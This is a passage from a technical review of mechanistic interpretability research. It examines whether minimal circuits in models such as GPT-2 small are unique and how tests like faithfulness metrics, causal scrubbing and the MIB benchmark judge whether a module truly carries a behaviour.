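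The head has no edge into its other two inputs, the query and the key, so it can't favor some tokens over others and should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the IOI circuit by hand, found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. It would therefore lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once, leaving the other name, which is the right answer, ahead. That would explain how such a short chain can do the task. In the full model, however, the head attends mainly to the right answer and lowers its score. If this reading is correct, we can learn little from the smallest known IOI sheaf about how GPT-2 small normally picks the name.

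Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. The drop is puzzling because cutting a single edge already breaks the chain. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges in the search, DiscoGP could no longer find IOI sheaves with more than 80 percent accuracy.

The search could find good sheaves without the three edges when every prompt put the names in the same order. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the edges aren't an essential core. But when the order is fixed, the right answer is always in the same position, so a sheaf can succeed without detecting which name repeats. Success at this easier task doesn't show that IOI can be done without the three edges.

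### The theorem and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many solutions. Suppose each component that a subset keeps adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores on each prompt. In a large enough network, there are more subsets than noticeably different totals, so some subsets must have nearly the same total. A small difference in scores can't change any answer if the right answer outscores the others by a wide enough margin. They prove that, under these conditions, two subsets with little overlap can both keep the full model's accuracy.

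The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem assumes two low-overlap subsets with matching totals, and a separate counting argument gives conditions under which such a pair must exist. The proof leaves out the rescaling step in real transformers. It also assumes that each component's contribution stays the same when most other components are removed, and that the subsets' outputs stay close to the full model's. The last assumption is needed because matching totals show only that the subsets agree with each other.

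The counting argument also guarantees little for a model as small as GPT-2 small. Counting each head or MLP layer as one contribution gives 156 contributions and about 10⁴⁷ subsets. Even if the tolerance is as large as the biggest single contribution and each prompt has only one score to match, the argument can guarantee a match on at most about 20 prompts. Many more matches may exist, but the evidence for them comes from the searches.

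### Whether the alternatives are in use

Chen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that several mechanisms for a task are present and active while the model runs normally. But they tested each sheaf with all other edges set to zero, and a search under that condition can assemble solutions that the model doesn't normally use.

Their completeness test is also evidence against two independent mechanisms. If the two IOI sheaves worked independently in the full model, removing the first should leave the second able to do the task. After that removal, the network still has 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, yet it scores 46.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Either the second sheaf needs the 96 shared edges, or the edges outside it interfere. The result isn't decisive, because DiscoGP's loss rewards finding a sheaf whose removal makes the rest of the network fail at the task.

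Researchers already knew of another kind of redundancy, in which some components compensate when others are ablated. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that do little on IOI until the main heads that copy the name are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar response during factual recall, where ablating one attention layer made another increase its effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final rescaling step, and part from small sets of neurons.

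Backup heads can give a task more than one minimal module. In a hypothetical model, head X adds 4 to the right answer's score, and head Y adds 4 only when X is missing. Ablating X therefore leaves the score unchanged, even though X normally contributes all 4 points. If the task requires a score of 4, X alone and Y alone are both minimal modules, but the intact model uses only X.

Chen and colleagues say their sheaves differ from backups because backups become active only after an ablation. But running a sheaf alone ablates everything else, so a sheaf made of backup components would also pass that test. To show that two sheaves are both in use, researchers would have to intervene on each one's internal values while the rest of the model runs normally.

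### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can also have different edges because the search chose arbitrarily between parts of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" must continue a later "A B C" with "D". The prompts used words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or a mix of frequencies as a control. Running ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

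Nearly all the variation between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search, although the circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands had an average edge overlap of 0.37, and two circuits from the same band, found with fresh examples, overlapped by only 0.39.

Makou and colleagues then examined the edges found for only one band. These edges could not do the task at all on their own. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

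They also transplanted internal states between prompts. In the four larger models, replacing the activations at the last token with those from a prompt in another frequency band made the model output the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time. Transplants between prompts in the same band worked no better. These results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem, because they come from late layers, where a model may already have chosen its answer, and two different computations could produce the same representation of that answer.

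A more convincing control shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

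These results don't refute Chen and colleagues, because the circuits in the two studies had to meet different requirements. Makou and colleagues mostly replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, which can support a circuit that would fail alone. When they used zeros instead, circuits in the three largest models performed near chance. They also didn't search for circuits with as little overlap as possible. They showed that a difference in edges is poor evidence of a difference in mechanism, but they say their results don't establish whether the models contain several independent pathways.

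### Groups of neurons that change an answer

The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This raised the question of whether such a set of neurons is unique. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions took two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To test a subset, Yavuz replaced its neurons' activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

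Overwriting all 12 neurons usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. On this question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Among the questions where overwriting the full group changed the answer, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets that could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

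Such pairs were more common when the model's original answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer led the intermediate answer by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data and calls the pattern exploratory.

These subsets are sufficient to change an answer, but not to produce it. If damaging either of two groups spoils the answer, the computation may depend on both. Overwriting also raised the score of "Simba" as well as lowering that of "Scar", so it did more than damage the original computation. The experiment therefore shows that there can be several places to redirect a computation, but not that a model has several modules for carrying it out.

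Yavuz's groups also depended on the question, with similar effects on rewordings but little effect on other two-step questions. A separate experiment on capital cities suggests that zero ablation can be misleading. Setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent, but giving them their values from other questions hardly changed the lead. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every city, so they probably carried no information specific to the question.

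### One task, several mechanisms

A model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of what a researcher calls one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by creating variants of four tasks, for example IOI with two people and IOI with three. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and in two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then ran each circuit on the other variants.

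Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. A circuit counted as failing if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise, so some failures may be small, but others were large. For example, in a task that required Qwen2.5-7B to recall which object is in which box, the circuit for the first object listed recovered 93 percent of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one on questions about that object, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth.

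One-way transfer can occur when one circuit contains the mechanism for both variants, so it is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure to transfer in either direction. The results also differed by task, with all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferring both ways. Makou and colleagues' copying task is a sequence-completion task, so their finding of a single mechanism may not extend to tasks like recalling objects in boxes.

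Rai and colleagues also showed that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. A circuit found for addition failed on the box task, and a circuit found for the box task did little better on addition. But when they ran one search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, it found a circuit that recovered 92 percent of the model's preference on addition and 70 percent on boxes. All but 2 percent of its edges were in at least one of the separate circuits. Finding one faithful circuit for a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for every example.

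### What "the smallest module" can still mean

The smallest size can be a definite number even if several modules share it. Anyone who only wants to save memory can use any of those modules. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to researchers either, if an explanation lets them predict and control the network.

A researcher can instead look for a core that the solutions share. The strictest core contains only the components found in every solution, so each new solution can shrink it. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. The core therefore depends on the cutoff. Li and Subramani, for example, kept components found in at least half of the circuits for individual examples. There may also be no core,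 as with {A, B} and {C}, which share no components.

Makou and colleagues suggest treating the subgraphs that a search can return as an equivalence class, a set whose members can stand in for one another. Researchers would then claim that the model performs a certain computation, which any member of the class can represent. This is useful only if they say what the members must have in common. Requiring only that members give the same answers is a loose condition, since even a single one of Méloux and colleagues' tiny subnetworks had hundreds of possible interpretations.

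A stricter condition can make the class much smaller. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with several random seeds. When the loss rewarded only choosing the right name, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.06. When the circuits had to match GPT-2 small's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.34.

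## Tests that show a module carries the behaviour

Correct answers alone don't show which components the parent model uses, so Wang and colleagues set three stricter criteria for their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit has 26 attention heads, some of which detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

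### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average amount by which the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's when everything outside C is replaced with average values. C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model after ablating a set of components K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
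- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In the earlier example, head X adds 4 to the right answer's score, and head Y adds 4 only when X is missing. The circuit {X} is faithful because it scores 4, the same as the full model. It isn't complete, because ablating X lowers the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 4. The circuit {X, Y} is complete, and it passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test because ablating Y once X is gone lowers the score from 4 to 0. It would fail the stricter definition of "minimal" used earlier, since X alone does the task. Wang and colleagues' version keeps backup components such as Y, which someone compressing the model would remove.

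In the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the correct name's lead over the wrong one was 87 percent of the full model's 3.56 logits, a gap of 0.46. Every head in the circuit affected this lead when some set of other heads was removed, though a few changed it by only about 1 percent of its full value. Ablating the same random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same function, in both the circuit and the model left their leads close. But a greedy search for the sets that would separate them most found differences of up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit is not complete.

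"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its performance differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the circuit that included those heads. But when random sets of its heads were ablated in both the simpler circuit and the full model, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was missing relevant heads.

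### Causal scrubbing

These criteria concern only which components belong in a circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a claim about what components do by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true.

In the post's main example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A records whether the first number exceeds 3, B records whether the second does, D records whether either does, and C is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows. For a component with a claimed role, it picks a random input on which the claimed value is the same. For irrelevant components,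 it picks any random input. The score is

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed its loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled its loss when each output is compared with the label of a random input.

Redwood Research applied this test to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that three heads send the important information to the output, and it described how they compute it. Testing the description of the first two heads recovered 88 percent, testing that of the third recovered 84 percent, and testing both together recovered only 72 percent. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. Here, a single run used up to 51 different inputs. For heads that continue a repeated sequence, the simplest explanation recovered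 35 percent, and adding several pathways raised this to 86 percent.

A high score still doesn't prove that the hypothesis is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis that ignores components working against the right answer can also look more complete than it is. Replacing related activations independently can cancel errors that the real model makes. Suppose two error terms are always equal, both 1 or both −1. Their sum is 2 or −2, so its average square is 4. With independent replacements they cancel half the time, so the average square falls to 2 and the scrubbed model looks better than the real one. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific wherever that lowers the score most.

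### Comparison with chance

A figure like 87 percent is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

In the equivalence test, the circuit should outscore the full model on 40 to 60 percent of the prompts. In the independence test, the scores of the network without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. In the minimality test, removing an edge from the circuit should do more damage than removing most edges on random paths that the researchers add to the circuit.

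| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

About 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges and 50 percent of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits come from GPT-2 small, while the circuits that did better come from much smaller transformers.

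The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no significant problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

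Their less demanding tests compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model did. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models, including the two that failed all three strict tests, also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network.

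### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, puts search methods on a common scale. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its circuit tests, which use four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and the ARC science questions. Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model, and MIB computes for each

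f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is the lead of the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt. A value of 1 means the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

MIB combines the values of f across circuit sizes into two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If f were 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but CMD would be 0.4.

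The table gives some CMD results. The middle rows come from attribution patching with three different replacement values during the search, but the final scoring always used activations from altered prompts.

| Search method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Colors, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Hard ARC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
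| Least harmful constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | Not run |
| Altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Best of all methods | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

By this measure, the best methods are already close to the best possible score on IOI, but they have more room to improve on the difficult science questions. In the shared task, combining several methods' scores gave the best CPR results, and discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples worked well for CMD.

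The two measures favour different circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, one refinement of attribution patching had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so the two scores must come from different selections of components. The selection with the high CPR gives the right answer a much larger advantage than the full model does.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced MAttr, a method that ranked first on the leaderboard when the paper appeared, with an average score of 5.6. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) then compared MAttr's circuits with those of a new method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had a higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr's average is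 worse than that of the random circuits in the table, though this comparison is rough because the two evaluations built circuits from different kinds of components.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that lower the right answer's score, because small circuits that include those components have a low f. This objection is fair if the purpose is to rank components by influence, but not if it is to copy the parent, because a small circuit with a low f is a poor copy however influential its components are.

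### How the score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reported that faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate, and later results confirm this. In the MIB table, changing only the replacement value used in the search lowered the CMD for GPT-2 small from 0.29 to 0.03. Part of that improvement probably comes from using the same kind of replacement in the search and the scoring.

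Shi and colleagues ablated the published circuits for IOI and greater-than by replacing their activations with ones from altered prompts. This changed the model's scores on those tasks more than ablating the entire model in the same way. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. Replacing every activation amounts to running the model on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two prompts, which may push the scores further from normal. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

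Comparing the module with random components doesn't solve this problem. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, zeroing the chosen neurons did damage that zeroing 12 random neurons did not, and the damage was nearly the same on ten new questions. Only resampling suggested that the neurons carried no information about the particular city. In a separate experiment on two-step questions, which used a different set of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the neurons' values with zeros did about as much damage as replacing them with values from other questions. Such agreement is better evidence that the neurons carry information about the question.

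### The full list

No single test can expose every way a module might be misleading. The table lists the main tests. Some do not apply to a distilled student model, because it isn't part of its teacher.

| Test | Mistake it can expose | Use on a distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Run the module alone | It needs information from the rest of the parent | Yes |
| Ablate it in the parent | The parent doesn't rely on it | Impossible, since the teacher doesn't contain it |
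| Measure the harm to unrelated tasks | It consists of general-purpose parts | Only by testing the student's other abilities |
| Try inputs unlike the search data | It uses a shortcut or memorized answers | Yes |
| Compare it with the parent where the parent errs | It does the task in its own way | Yes, with an unrelated teacher as a control |
| Check what each part does in the intact parent | Parts changed roles when the rest disappeared | Only by pairing parts of the two networks |
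| Use several kinds of ablation | The replacement value caused the result | Only when studying circuits inside the student |
| Repeat the search | The choice of parts is partly arbitrary | Yes, by repeating the training |
| Search for a meaningless rule | The mask can assemble an ability from unrelated parts | Uninformative, since training can teach such a rule |
| Search a network with random weights | The mask supplied the ability | No, since there is no mask |
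| Try random masks of equal size | Any part of that size would do | No, since there is no mask |
| If there was retraining, train an equal-sized network from scratch on the same data | The retraining taught the ability | Yes, with ordinary labels instead of the teacher's outputs |

The test on the parent's errors is particularly useful when a researcher can predict an error before seeing it. Because the IOI circuit detects repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 small to make more errors when both names repeat. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the inserted sentence used the name that already repeated, the share was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples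 without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why the examples work. They also didn't test the isolated circuit on these examples.

Researchers rarely use a standard test for the roles of individual components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks, including MIB, measure whether a method finds the right components, not whether those components are explained correctly. A circuit can therefore have an excellent CMD even if the explanation of its components is wrong.

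### An invented module

In an invented example, a parent network has 500 attention heads and MLP layers, and a search finds 30 that seem to add two-digit numbers. The search uses only sums without carrying, such as 23 + 45. It doesn't retrain any weights, so there is no need to compare the module with a network trained from scratch.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on new sums without carrying | 94% correct (parent 96%) | Pass |
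| Ablated in the parent | Addition falls to 20%, compared with 90% after ablating 30 random components | Pass |
| Unrelated tasks after the same ablation | Verb agreement falls from 98% to 31%, capital cities from 90% to 17% | Fail |
| Sums with carrying, such as 27 + 45 | 38% correct (parent 95%) | Fail |
| Parent's errors | The parent made only 8 errors in 200 sums | Undecided |
| Roles of the parts | The main heads attend to the same digits in the module and the parent | Pass |
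| Zeros, means and resampling | 91%, 94% and 92% correct | Pass |
| Five repeated searches | 24 of the 30 components appear every time | Pass |
| Meaningless rule of similar complexity | Needs 110 components | Pass |
| Same search on random weights | At most 3% correct | Pass |
| Random masks of 30 components | 2% correct | Pass |

By Li and Subramani's formula, the module's necessity is (90 − 20)/96, or 0.73. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ablating the module lowers the addition score by 76 points and the scores on the two unrelated tasks by an average of 70. Most of its components are probably general-purpose. The controls suggest that the parent's trained weights supply the ability to add without carrying, but the parent must use something else when digits carry. The first two tests alone would have led a researcher to mistake this for a dedicated addition module.

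### How the published modules do

None of the published modules discussed so far has undergone every test on the list. A dash in the table means that the main experiments give no result for that test.

| Module | Works alone or with fixed background values | Needed in the parent | Specific to its task | Unfamiliar inputs | Same roles or errors as the parent | Repeats and controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
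| IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues | 87% of the lead, with means | More than random edges | – | – | Predicted errors on repeated names | Beats random circuits |
| Pruned GPT-2 networks of García-Carrasco and colleagues | 96.5% on IOI | – | – | – | Keep some hand-found heads | Five runs; small trained students mostly fail |
| IOI sheaves of Chen and colleagues | 100%, with zeros | Rest scores 46%, but the search rewards this | – | – | – | 20 sheaves share 11 edges |
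| Python networks of Michaud and colleagues | Yes, after retraining | – | – | – | – | Random pruning does as well after retraining |
| Sparse circuits of Gao and colleagues | Reach the target loss, with means | Yes | – | – | Predicted errors on long lists | Circuits in dense models are 16 times larger |
| Circuits in sparse story models | Most runs reach the target loss | – | – | Many fail on names of the same gender | Some parts change roles | A meaningless rule needs three times as many parts |
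| Six weight subcomponents for "her" | Probability 0.895 | At least one is | – | Work on one similar prompt | No part directs attention | An adversary defeats them |
| Head-and-MLP circuits of Li and Subramani | – | Yes, for most tasks | Hardly | – | – | Two ranking methods largely disagree |

Specificity is the biggest gap in testing. Only one row has a result for it, and that result is poor. Unfamiliar inputs are the next biggest gap, even though Friedman and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both found failures on such inputs.

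### Whether the list is too strict

One could object that a list of tests nobody has completed is useless as a standard. The only circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests came from networks compiled from known programs. A developer of causal scrubbing later called its score the most reasonable measure available but doubted that faithful explanations of realistic models are achievable, and now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks.

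A module may also fail some of the tests because it describes the parent correctly. Li and Subramani suggest that models might reuse the same parts for many tasks because this helps them generalize. If addition depends on a general-purpose MLP layer, a correct explanation has to include that layer and will fail the specificity test. Requiring perfect results on all the tests would therefore rule out some true explanations. Leaving a test out still limits what anyone can claim, so which tests are essential depends on the claim.

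A module extracted for compression has to work alone on the inputs its users will supply, including unusual ones, whether or not the parent network relied on it. If the module needed retraining, the most important test is comparing it with an equal-sized network trained from scratch, because this shows whether starting from the parent helped.

When the goal is to explain how the parent network produces a behaviour, showing that the intact parent needs the module and what each part does matters more than perfect accuracy. A circuit that makes the same errors as the parent on unusual inputs is more informative than one that scores higher by avoiding them. The researcher also needs to try several kinds of ablation and to search for a circuit that computes a meaningless rule. Without these tests, the explanation may describe an artefact of the mask. Repeating the search shows which parts of the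 explanation depend on chance.

When the goal is to remove an ability, ablating the module has to eliminate that ability on every kind of input, including inputs the search never saw, and leave other tasks intact. Whether the module can work alone hardly matters. The module must include any backup components, because they can take over when the main ones are ablated. In GPT-2 small, for example, IOI performance fell by only 5 percent when Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name. Another test is to train the edited model briefly and see whether the ability returns, but most circuit studies omit it.
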